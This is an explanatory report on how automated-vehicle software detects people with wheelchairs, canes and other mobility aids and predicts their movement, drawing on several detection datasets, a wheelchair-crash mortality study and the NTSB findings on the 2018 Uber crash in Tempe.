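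A forecaster that received only past positions would treat her like any other object approaching the road. The mistake becomes possible when the forecaster also uses the direction she faces. Engineers choose how much weight a Kalman filter gives to new measurements, but a learned forecaster acquires its weights in training. If people in the training data nearly always travelled the way they faced, nothing in training would have corrected a network for relying on the direction a person faces when it should have relied on velocity. A system with good sensors could therefore still make the mistake, even though those sensors make it avoidable.

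The sensors also limit how well the car can measure a person's velocity. Radar measures only the part of it that points towards or away from the sensor. If the woman is 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, and crosses at right angles to the car's path at 1.5 metres per second, the radar measures only about 0.15 metres per second. Most lidars measure only position, so the tracker needs several frames to estimate velocity reliably, and the estimate is worse with a camera alone.

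Measuring the woman's movement comes too late if she has not yet started moving. Suppose she is sitting still with her back to the road, one metre from the path of a car that is 22 metres away and travelling at 30 mph. She sets off backwards, accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. After half a second she has moved 12 centimetres, which a tracker might only just distinguish from noise. If the car then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it stops about 2.5 metres short of her. If it brakes 0.4 seconds later, it reaches her at about 14 mph.

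The learned expectation matters most in that situation, because it determines whether the car slows down before she moves. If the model expects her to leave in the direction she faces, the planner has no reason to slow down. The tracker has just as little history when someone emerges from behind a parked van.

Changes of direction are also hard to predict, and Treviranus described her friend's path as very erratic. Velocity over the last half-second is a poor guide to where someone will go if they are about to swerve. *SAIL* (2026), which proposes a method for forecasting rare movements, identifies two kinds of difficult case in nuScenes: sharp turns, where the future path departs from the past heading, and abrupt changes of speed. In its examples, an existing model predicts the general direction of a turn correctly but gets the end point wrong. These examples were chosen as illustrations,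 so they do not show how often this happens.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Developers can try to correct this by giving unusual examples more weight in training, but the effect depends on which examples they choose. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which each frame favours "backwards" by 3 to 1.

| Training data | Starting odds on "forwards" | Frames needed to reverse the prediction |
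|---|---:|---:|
| 999 forwards, 1 backwards | 500 to 1 | 6 |
| The same, with every example copied ten times | 908 to 1 | 7 |
| The same, with only the backward example counted 100 times | 9.9 to 1 | 3 |
| 20 forwards, 1 backwards | 10.5 to 1 | 3 |

In the second row, a developer has given extra weight to wheelchair users in general and made the problem slightly worse. Something like this may have happened in the reported test. In a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), Treviranus said that some developers had oversampled the wheelchair data, meaning that they used those examples more often than they occurred. The interview dates the first test to 2013 instead of 2015. She did not say what the oversampled recordings showed, but if everyone in them moved forwards, one would expect the models to become more confident, as they did.

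Giving extra weight to only the backward example works much better in the table, but the model now gives every wheelchair user a 9% chance of moving backwards, so the car will brake needlessly more often. All hundred copies of the example also show the same woman in the same chair, so a network may learn to recognise her instead of the way she moves.

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why small classes are prone to this. They simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 features each, 15% of them in the minority class, and trained a classifier that separated the two classes perfectly. It did so by shifting the scores of borderline training examples to the correct side, which affected more than half of the minority class. The scores of new examples are not shifted in this way, so many more of them end up on the wrong side. Lyu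 and colleagues show that adjusting the classifier's margin for the size of each class reduces the effect. But the developer must know which examples belong to the minority, and the label "wheelchair" does not distinguish people who travel backwards from other wheelchair users.

In her 2020 talk, Treviranus described her own proposal, an experiment that her group calls the "lawnmower of justice". It removes the top of the bell curve, where most people's data lie, so that a model cannot do well by learning only the typical case. The last row of the table is a crude version, which discards all but 20 of the forward examples. This would help even if the data contained no backward travellers, because it makes the model less sure about everybody. Twenty forward examples alone give odds of 21 to 1, which three frames would also reverse.

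The model would also have learned about other chairs, streets and weather from the discarded recordings, so a developer would need to show that discarding them did more good than harm. Treviranus called the lawnmower "a very early model". She said that systems that give weight to unusual cases respond better to the unexpected, but she gave no figures, and the idea still needs testing.

Developers can also create rare examples. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) finds recorded scenes where a forecaster fails, generates new scenes based on them and trains on the results. This halved one measure of extreme errors, while a naive version brought only modest gains. In *AMD*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) randomly alter recorded paths and group similar rare ones together. They report the best results on rare paths in nuScenes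 and in a pedestrian dataset.

These results are encouraging for people who swerve or stop suddenly. They may help less with someone who follows an ordinary path but faces backwards while travelling, because a search for unusual paths could miss her. A developer who knows about this case could simulate it by turning some of the recorded wheelchair users around without changing their paths.

### Several paths, uncertainty and body pose

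A forecaster gives the planner several possible paths, and one of them could go backwards, but all six of a model's predicted paths might instead go forwards at slightly different speeds and angles. If one did go backwards, the model with 10 examples would give it a probability of 8.3%, while the model with 1,000 examples would give it about 0.1%, and a planner that ignored anything below 1% would discard it. A planner could instead weigh each path by how much harm a collision would do, but it would then slow down for many people who were never going to enter the road.

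Another approach is to detect when a prediction is unreliable. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) combined three forecasting models and found that their predictions differed widely in rare cases. Taking a weighted average of the predicted paths reduced the error, mostly where the models predicted the same manoeuvre (turning or going straight) but different exact routes. Averaging would be a bad idea for the wheelchair user, because if one model predicted that she would move forwards at 1.5 metres per second and another predicted the same speed backwards, the average would show her as stationary. The difference between the predictions would be more useful as a warning to slow down, but there would be no warning if all the models were trained on similar recordings and made the same wrong prediction.

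Standard checks for unfamiliar inputs performed poorly in Su and colleagues' experiments. When set to flag 5% of familiar images, the most common check caught only 12 to 16% of unfamiliar ones on the three larger ImageNet-based tests, and 6% on wildlife photographs. Adjusting the confidence scores after training reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar kinds slightly, from 21.7 to 17.8 points in the main experiment. Such a check would probably miss the backward traveller.

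Body pose is more promising because it could supply the cue that made a single case so valuable in the worked example. Priisalu points out that many planning models still represent pedestrians as boxes. But pose is hard to measure from a car because pedestrians are often distant and partly hidden. A model must also have learned what an unusual pose means, or it may make the wrong prediction in more detail.

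Kim, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Text to Blind Motion*, studied people whom pose models had left out. Eleven blind or low-vision people wore motion sensors while walking eight outdoor routes with a cane or guide dog, producing 1,029 clips. Kim and colleagues note that many blind pedestrians do not face forward to signal that they are about to cross, and that some veer in open spaces. Existing models of human movement performed poorly on the new data, but part of the test was to generate movement from a written description, a quite different task from predicting where a pedestrian will be in three seconds.

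Priisalu also proposes adjusting the forecast to the individual as the car observes them. For Adam, the car would base its forecast on what he has done since he came into view instead of on what wheelchair users usually do. She warns that less than half a second of observation is too short to learn a person's habits, so the method would work better for someone already halfway across the road than for someone just leaving the kerb.

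## How well detectors find people with wheelchairs, walkers, crutches and canes

None of these forecasting methods can help someone the car has not detected. Human drivers also overlook pedestrians, and some indirect evidence suggests that they overlook wheelchair users more often than people on foot. Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, estimated that between 2006 and 2012 American pedestrians in wheelchairs died in road crashes at a rate 36% higher than the general population.

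Nobody had a full count of these deaths, so Kraemer and Benton made two partial ones. The federal database of fatal crashes listed 185 of the dead as wheelchair users, and a search of newspapers found 107. Only 37 people were on both lists. The newspapers had therefore reported a fifth of the deaths on the federal list, and if they reported a fifth of all such deaths, the total was about 535. Ecologists count animals in the same way and call the method capture-recapture. With a correction for small samples, the estimate is:

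(107 + 1) × (185 + 1) / (37 + 1) − 1 ≈ 528

The estimated 528 deaths have a 95% confidence interval of 409 to 647. Over 25.5 million person-years of wheelchair use, that is 2.07 deaths per 100,000 people per year, compared with 1.52 for the general population. The method assumes that the newspaper and federal lists are independent. If both relied on the same police reports, they would overlap too much and the true total would be higher. Police reports also leave out wheelchairs. Of the 70 deaths that only the newspapers linked to a wheelchair, 67 were in the federal database as ordinary pedestrian deaths.

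This rate is per person, not per road crossed, and it combines the chance of being hit with the chance of dying from the impact. Only men in wheelchairs had a higher rate, 3.95 compared with 2.15 for men in general. Women in wheelchairs died slightly less often than other women (0.73 compared with 0.91), though the difference could be due to chance. If drivers simply failed to notice wheelchairs, women in wheelchairs would probably be at greater risk too, unless they crossed far fewer roads.

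The evidence on conspicuity is thin. Police listed poor visibility of the wheelchair user as a factor in 15% of the crashes, and in 76% of those with a record of the driver's actions there was no sign of braking or swerving. Kraemer and Benton call both figures consistent with low conspicuity, but they give no matching figures for people on foot, whom drivers also hit without braking. Kraemer told Medical Xpress, in *Majority of car-pedestrian deaths happen to those in wheelchairs, often at intersections* (2015), that speed, location and height might make wheelchair users harder to see, and that the study was not designed to find the cause. (The headline is wrong. The estimate works out at about 75 deaths a year, out of nearly 5,000 pedestrians killed.)

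### Nine categories in a Montréal car park

The most detailed recent measurements of how well detectors find people with mobility aids come from *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), a dataset made at Polytechnique Montréal. Liu and colleagues fixed a camera to a four-metre pole, at two positions in an outdoor car park, and filmed graduate students using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. None of the students used a mobility aid in daily life. The three recordings, all from one day, produced more than 28,000 labelled images. The researchers took seven existing detectors that had already been trained on COCO, a large general photo collection, trained them further on most of the new images and tested them on the rest.

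The scores below are average precision, averaged over looser and stricter rules for how closely a detector's box must match the labelled one. YOLOX was the best detector overall, by a small margin.

| Category in PMMA | YOLOX | Range over seven detectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person pushing an occupied wheelchair, boxed as a group | 74.4% | 42.2–74.4% |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 72.2% | 34.9–72.2% |
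| Person in a wheelchair that someone else is pushing | 70.8% | 35.9–70.8% |
| The person pushing them | 59.9% | 26.3–59.9% |
| Person resting with a walker | 53.9% | 37.6–53.9% |
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1% | 23.1–44.1% |
| Person walking with a walker | 34.4% | 8.4–52.2% |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3% | 12.7–44.2% |
| Person with a cane | 8.8% | 4.7–14.0% |

All seven detectors scored higher on people alone in a wheelchair than on pedestrians without an aid. CenterPoint had the opposite result on Argoverse 2, where its score for wheelchairs was close to zero.

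YOLOX's low score on ordinary pedestrians reflects confusion between the labels "pedestrian" and "cane", and does not mean that it overlooks half of them. It scored 59.9% on people pushing wheelchairs, who are also upright and walking. When a detector labels a cane user "pedestrian", it loses points in the cane category for missing the cane user and in the pedestrian category for reporting a false pedestrian. Liu and colleagues report a great deal of confusion between these two labels, and the box counts are consistent with this. On the larger test recording, YOLOX with one of the trackers output 30,304 pedestrian boxes where there should have been 17,383, although its total for all categories was only about 10% too high.

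The detectors also confused wheelchair users with walker users, which would probably make little difference to a car's braking.

Liu and colleagues then ran three tracking programs on the output of the five best detectors. They scored the results with HOTA, which measures both how well a system finds people and how well it keeps track of which person is which. The best combination scored 54.9% on one test recording and 79.4% on the other. The lower figure is fairer because the detectors had trained on about nine-tenths of the frames in the other recording. The choice of tracker made little difference.

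On the harder recording, the best combination split 35 true tracks into 451. Each break discards the history used to estimate the person's velocity. Label changes may cause some of these breaks, since many trackers do not link a "pedestrian" box to a "cane" box. If so, a labelling error that looks harmless in a single image could still spoil the forecast of the person's movement.

### Missed or mislabelled

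An earlier dataset separates missed people from mislabelled ones, which average precision cannot do. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users*, filmed 34 able-bodied volunteers at a junction on the campus of Graz University of Technology, over three days in 2022, from the height of a traffic camera. They trained four sizes of YOLOv5, an older detector, and counted what happened to each person in the test images. These are the results for the largest size, with a confidence threshold of 0.4:

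| Person | Right label | Wrong label | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 89.7% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Wheelchair user | 96.8% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Rollator (wheeled walker) user | 92.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Crutch user | 70.1% | 29.0% | 0.9% |
| Cane user | 64.3% | 34.1% | 1.7% |

The detector missed wheelchair users half as often as ordinary pedestrians. It missed people with crutches or canes even less often, but mislabelled about a third of them.

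Pedestrians' higher miss rates are partly due to how Mohr and colleagues built the dataset. The pedestrian class includes tiny figures on the far pavement, which any detector would find harder. Annotators also used the labels "cane" and "crutch" only when they could see the aid, and otherwise labelled the person a pedestrian. As a result, distant and half-hidden cane users ended up in the pedestrian class, while the cane class kept those who were easier to detect. The miss rates are still decent evidence that a trained detector has no special difficulty finding people with mobility aids, but they do not prove that a cane makes anyone easier to detect.

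Size explains most of the difference in how well detectors find wheelchairs and canes. The Montréal camera captured a 110-degree view in an image 2,208 pixels wide. At ten metres, a wheelchair 65 centimetres wide would span about 50 pixels and a cane two centimetres thick about 1.5. At 30 metres, the wheelchair would span about 17 pixels and the cane only half a pixel. A wheelchair's large wheels and frame are also distinctive, whereas a cane can look like a trouser seam, an umbrella or a railing.

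Mohr and colleagues gave image classifiers boxes that people had drawn, so the software only had to choose the label. The classifiers were correct about 99% of the time for wheelchair users and for pedestrians, but 73% to 85% of the time for people with canes or crutches. The largest networks were not reliably the best, which suggests that the detail was often missing from the image. Blur also obscures the thin parts of a wheelchair. Ahmed and colleagues trained networks to tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones, which depends on details such as hand rims and joysticks. On a measure combining precision and recall, the best network scored 0.89 for sharp photographs and 0.60 for the most heavily blurred ones.

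If a car labels a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian, the error matters little at the moment of detection. It may matter later, if the car's software predicts an ordinary walking pace and treats the lane as clear too soon. At a traffic light, the label can directly affect how long someone has to cross. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a thermal camera that extends the green phase by up to six seconds for people with wheelchairs, crutches, rollators or walking sticks, and by up to eight for people with a blind person's cane. Someone whose stick the camera failed to recognise would have to cross in the standard time.

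Confusion over the label can also cause a detector to miss someone. Suppose a detector gives one person scores of 0.35 for "cane", 0.3 for "crutch" and 0.3 for "pedestrian". All three are below the threshold of 0.4, so the software discards the box, even though the scores together indicate that somebody is probably there. Mohr and colleagues tried to prevent this by also training the detector to output the broader label "person", which can pass the threshold when none of the specific labels does.

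They report that this cut both false alarms and misses by up to half, whatever the size of the model. Their figures support only the claim about false alarms, which fell in all four model sizes (from 609 to 226 in the largest). Misses fell in two and rose in the other two, from 255 to 295 in the smallest and from 227 to 264 in the largest. The idea is sensible, and a car that brakes for any "person" would benefit from it, but this experiment does not show that the method finds more people.

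Results on an older dataset had already suggested that detectors learn to recognise mobility aids easily. For *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022) collected 2,000 pictures, mainly from the internet, and sorted the people in them into four classes: children, elderly people, people with a disability and everyone else ("non-vulnerable"). All five detectors they trained did best on people with a disability. YOLOX scored 68.0% on that class and 47.8% on the non-vulnerable class.

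Sharma and colleagues suggest that the regular shapes of wheelchairs and canes helped detection. That is plausible for wheelchairs, but the dataset puts every aid in one class, so it cannot show whether canes helped or hurt. The other classes were also harder to label. "Elderly" meant anyone who looked 50 or older to the first author, so a detector could lose points for classifying someone near that age differently.

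Unlike ordinary driving data, these three datasets contain plenty of examples of people with mobility aids. The Graz training images contain 3,907 labelled wheelchair users and 10,518 pedestrians, a ratio of roughly one to three. In nuScenes, there is one wheelchair user for every 414 adults.

### Detectors that had never seen a wheelchair

Detectors do much worse when their training data contains few or no mobility aids. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) added wheelchair users and blind people with canes to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They generated 72,000 images, some from four virtual cameras around a car and some from pavement height. They used these to test two versions of a standard network that outlines each person pixel by pixel, one trained on COCO and the other on the street dataset Cityscapes.

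| Training | Other people | Wheelchair users | Blind people with canes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO only | 30.2% | 8.9% | 36.0% |
| COCO, then simulated images | 62.8% | 31.3% | 47.4% |
| Cityscapes only | 19.4% | 1.2% | 24.4% |
| Cityscapes, then simulated images | 63.0% | 31.5% | 48.0% |

Without extra training, the network's score for wheelchair users was less than a third of its score for other people. Zhang and colleagues also found lower scores for wheelchair users in a set of 383 real images, most of them from online videos. The COCO version scored 48.8% on other people and 22.5% on wheelchair users, and the Cityscapes version scored 35.7% and 4.5%.

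The Cityscapes figures may exaggerate the problem. That dataset's rules label wheelchair users as "rider", so a network that followed them would get no credit in this test for finding a person. COCO has no such rule, so its results better show how a detector performs without special training.

Training on simulated wheelchair users alone greatly improved detection in simulation but made it worse in real images. A COCO-trained network scored 22.5% on real wheelchair users, but only 5.1% after simulated training was added. Adding real training images instead raised the score to 28.2%, and adding a mixture of real and simulated ones raised it to 30.3%. The score for other people fell by about ten points in the process, perhaps because there were so few real training images.

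Even after training, wheelchair users remained the hardest people to find in X-World, although they were among the easiest in Montréal and Graz. This is partly because the tasks differed. Liu and colleagues drew one box around the wheelchair and its user. Zhang and colleagues required the network to outline the person alone, with the wheelchair as a separate object. Spokes and armrests break up the person's outline, so a network could score badly even if it found the person every time.

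The choice of wheelchairs probably matters more for a real car. The Montréal detectors were trained and tested on the same three wheelchairs. Zhang and colleagues kept some designs out of the training images. In unfamiliar towns, the score for wheelchair users was 38.0% with familiar designs and 26.0% with unfamiliar ones, while the score for other people hardly changed. Real streets contain sports chairs, reclining chairs and heavy powered ones, so the 72.2% from the car park probably overstates how well the detectors would do there. Ahmed and colleagues left 75 of the Montréal images out of their work because their annotators judged the wheelchairs to be powered, while the dataset describes them as self-propelled. About two-thirds of the wheelchairs in the fatal crashes Kraemer and Benton studied were electric.

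The network scored below 1% on canes in every simulated test and no higher than 1.8% on real images. But it outlined the people holding them fairly well, and on real images it scored higher on blind people with canes than on anyone else. Zhang and colleagues attribute that higher score to online videos that show one person in the middle of the picture.

### Hidden legs and unusual poses

One reason why an untrained detector might struggle with wheelchair users is that it relies on legs. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians whom cars had filmed in 31 European cities. Annotators had marked 17 points on each body and noted which ones were hidden. With the confidence threshold at 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average, and some poses raised that figure considerably:

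| Difference between pedestrians | Extra misses, in percentage points | Cohen's h |
|---|---:|---:|
| An ankle, knee or hip is hidden | 21.1 | 0.51 |
| A wrist, elbow or shoulder is hidden | 12.2 | 0.30 |
| An ear, eye or the nose is hidden | 4.7 | 0.12 |
| Legs straight and together, not apart or bent | 6.8 | 0.16 |
| Seen from the side, not from behind | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| Seen from the side, not from the front | 3.0 | 0.07 |
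| Elbows straight, not bent | 4.9 | 0.12 |

Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions on a scale that does not depend on the number of people:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

By convention, an h of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With nearly 200,000 pedestrians, almost any difference is statistically significant, so h is more useful than significance. Only hidden joints have an average effect of at least 0.2. The effects of pose are real but slight, and they remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at pedestrians who appeared larger, most of whom were closer.

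The rows for hidden joints overlap because a parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides the knees too. The figure of 21.1 points therefore partly reflects how much of the person is hidden. It also varies widely between detectors. Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, missed 5.6% of pedestrians overall and about 6 points more when a lower joint was hidden. The larger general-purpose YOLOv12 model missed 18.9% overall and about 31 points more when a lower joint was hidden.

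The data has no category for wheelchair users, and the results suggest they could be either harder or easier to detect than other pedestrians. Wheels and footplates cover parts of the legs, and a parked car hides a seated person more easily. But detectors missed people with bent joints less often, and a seated person's knees are bent, as are their elbows when they push the rims. The net effect would depend on the detector and the view.

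Pose estimation, which locates a person's joints, has a clearer problem with wheelchairs. *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) shows a popular model placing a person's shins on their hand, on their upper body or on the wheels. The model failed to detect one wheelchair dancer. These failures were selected as examples, so they do not give an error rate, but they suggest that a car that infers pedestrians' intentions from their posture could misread wheelchair users.

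Huang and colleagues responded by making artificial training images. They took 100 movements from a motion-capture collection and generated another 100 from written descriptions. They then attached the animated figures' legs to a wheelchair and varied the leg joints by up to 10 degrees so the figures would not look frozen. A game engine placed the figures in front of random backgrounds and produced 70,000 labelled images per dataset. Further training on these images made existing models better at finding wheelchair users and locating their joints.

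The method assumes that everyone has four limbs. Huang and colleagues also filtered out movements with a lot of leg motion before fixing the legs to the wheelchair. This is reasonable for most users but excludes people who push themselves along with their feet, as Adam, the friend Treviranus described in 2017, does. A car trained on these images might learn to locate his knees without having any examples of how they move.

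### From a pole to a moving car

The encouraging results from Montréal and Graz come from cameras mounted above the road, which can see over things that block a car's view. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair, with the top of her head 1.3 metres high, is two metres behind a parked car that is 1.45 metres tall. A camera at roof height on an approaching car cannot see her. A camera on a four-metre pole, ten metres from the parked car, can see her from about 0.94 metres up, including her head and shoulders. Both cameras could see someone standing in the same place.

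The fixed cameras also had easier light, with Liu and colleagues recording in sun and partial cloud. Sharma and colleagues noticed that all their detectors did poorly on pictures with dark backgrounds and often missed people of every class. Almost half of the deaths that Kraemer and Benton examined happened in the dark. A car's lidar would help at night, but all of these experiments tested detectors that used only camera images.

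Using volunteers was reasonable, because it let both teams publish unblurred footage without exposing anyone's medical condition. It probably does little harm to the detection scores, since a wheelchair looks much the same whoever sits in it. But it rules out studying movement. Mohr and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers would not move as real users do, and for that reason they labelled one frame every four seconds and did not try to analyse paths.

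Because the frames are four seconds apart, the 2.4% miss rate for wheelchair users also doesn't show whether the detector lost each person for an occasional frame or missed about one person in forty for their entire crossing. A tracker can fill in occasional missed frames, but if the detector missed someone throughout, perhaps because of an unusual wheelchair or a bad angle, a car would have no detection to brake for. Telling the two cases apart would require continuous video.

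The Montréal recordings are continuous, at 13 to 15 frames per second, but Liu and colleagues used them to test whether software could track people, not predict where they would go. The students could easily have filmed the comparison of forwards and backwards travel there too, but they could not have reproduced the erratic path of someone who has travelled backwards for years.

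## A person pushing a bicycle: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, and people with carts

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. Unlike the accounts of Treviranus's test, the evidence here includes the car's logs, which record how the software labelled Herzberg and predicted her path. The logs appear in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

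### From detection to impact

The car was heading north at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from its left to its right, under street lights but well away from any crosswalk. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was three metres out from the central median. Every later label in the table came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
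|---:|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 102 m | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
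| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The distances come from adding up the logged speeds, and they agree to within about three metres with the two that the NTSB gives. (The text of the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, gives "other" as the first label, but its table agrees with the final report.)

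At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round the right-hand side of an object it had classed as stationary. Herzberg was walking to the right, so the plan led the car towards where she was heading. Three tenths of a second later, the software relabelled her as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the car's own lane. This prediction was also wrong, but it placed her directly in front of the car, and the software then treated the situation as an emergency for the first time.

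### How a new label erased her history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal assigned according to its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to drive along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions and predicted its path as if it had just appeared.

Each time the label changed, the software had to measure the object's velocity again. If each lidar position is typically off by 10 centimetres, a velocity calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart would typically be off by 1.4 metres per second (√2 × 0.1 / 0.1). Herzberg was walking at only about 1.7 metres per second, judging by the lane widths in the report. Positions a full second apart would reduce the error to 0.14, but the software often lost her position history before it covered that long. Her label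 changed five times, not counting the 1.1 seconds in which it switched back and forth.

Label changes may also have broken up tracks in the Montréal car park, but in Tempe the NTSB could match each loss of tracking history to a label change.

But the lost history explains only part of the failure. The software kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact. Herzberg walked nearly two metres sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Although it had about a second of her movement to work with, it seems to have given more weight to the goal attached to the label. It is hard to be sure, because the NTSB notes that the predictions depended on many factors it does not list. Treviranus gave much the same explanation for her friend's case, but there the expectation came from training data, whereas Uber's seems to have come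 from a design rule.

The NTSB does not explain why the label kept changing. One likely reason is that the combined outline of Herzberg and the bicycle looked a lot like a cyclist from a distance. She had the bicycle on her left and the car was coming from her right, so her body was between the car and the frame, with a wheel sticking out on either side. Most public datasets would still count her as a pedestrian.

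### Crossing away from a crosswalk

The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their measured velocity, and only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

The NTSB is not entirely consistent about how this affected Herzberg. In one passage, it says the software never labelled her a pedestrian, because she was away from a crosswalk. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross mid-block. The second version fits the rest of the report better, since its description of the software includes no rule tying the label to a crosswalk.

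Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without a crosswalk. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Safety operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber had trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. A system that does not expect people to cross between intersections is weakest there. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added in a statement to the report that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections.

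Herzberg was breaking the law by crossing where she did. Four signs on the median told people to use the crosswalk, about 115 metres away, although a decorative brick pattern beside them looked like a path. Her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgment, and the NTSB lists her crossing as a contributing factor. But Arizona law requires drivers to take care not to hit any pedestrian on the road, including one who should not be there.

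### The delayed braking

Uber worried that its software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so it capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision would take more than that, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

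In Tempe, this pause lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car covered about 19 of its last 22 metres during it. The pause probably made less difference than the limit on how quickly braking could build up. At Uber's permitted rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time left. Even if the software had begun braking at once, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

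Without those limits, the car might have stopped in time. Police tests found that it could brake at 9 metres per second squared on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, and it had 22. Brakes need a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and because the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

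Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. It had also designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster. But when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard car of the same model either stopped in time or slowed down considerably. Apparently, an ordinary driver-assistance system could handle a person pushing a bicycle even though Uber's far more elaborate system could not.

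### The safety operator

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was watching television on her phone. Video shows that she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

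According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to brake. That looks cautious, given how short a distance the car needed to stop. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. (The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there.)

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that anybody's vigilance would fade after so many uneventful trips round the same route, so it makes little sense to treat the operator as the main cause and Uber as a lesser one.

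He has a point about the design. The NTSB says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had also removed the second person from its cars about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the video of the one who remained. But the operator's phone was streaming the programme before the car reached a public road, so it is hard to say that the operator's attention faded during the drive. Uber's braking rules relied on a person taking over within about a second, with no alert, and for a developer that matters more than who deserves the blame.

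### Did the car fail to recognise a pedestrian?

News reports often blame the crash on a failure of recognition. WNYC's headline, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, is accurate in that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. But a reader could easily take "did not recognize" to mean that the car did not detect her, when it had detected her from more than 100 metres away. Smart Cities Dive wrongly included "pedestrian" among the labels the software switched between.

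The car detected Herzberg with plenty of time to stop. Within Uber's own braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph, and it had that much road left until roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact. Slowing down might also have been enough. If the car had started braking 3.9 seconds before the impact at about 2 metres per second squared, as a driver might for a traffic light, it would have reached her path a second later. Herzberg would have walked another 1.7 metres in that second, which would have taken her out of its way or very nearly.

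A stable label would not necessarily have been enough to produce that braking:

| If the software had kept this label throughout | Likely prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Probably that she would cross | The software could use the measured velocity of someone it consistently labelled a pedestrian |
| Bicycle or vehicle | Uncertain | About a second of "bicycle" still gave the wrong path; a longer history might have corrected it |
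| Other | Stationary | The software treated such objects as static however they moved |

Even without the correct label, the software could have predicted her path if it had kept her past positions through every change of label and used past positions to predict the movement of every kind of object. Generic obstacle detection is therefore useful in practice, but only if the software also tracks the obstacle's movement. Uber's software did detect a generic obstacle when it classified her as "other", but it then treated her as stationary.

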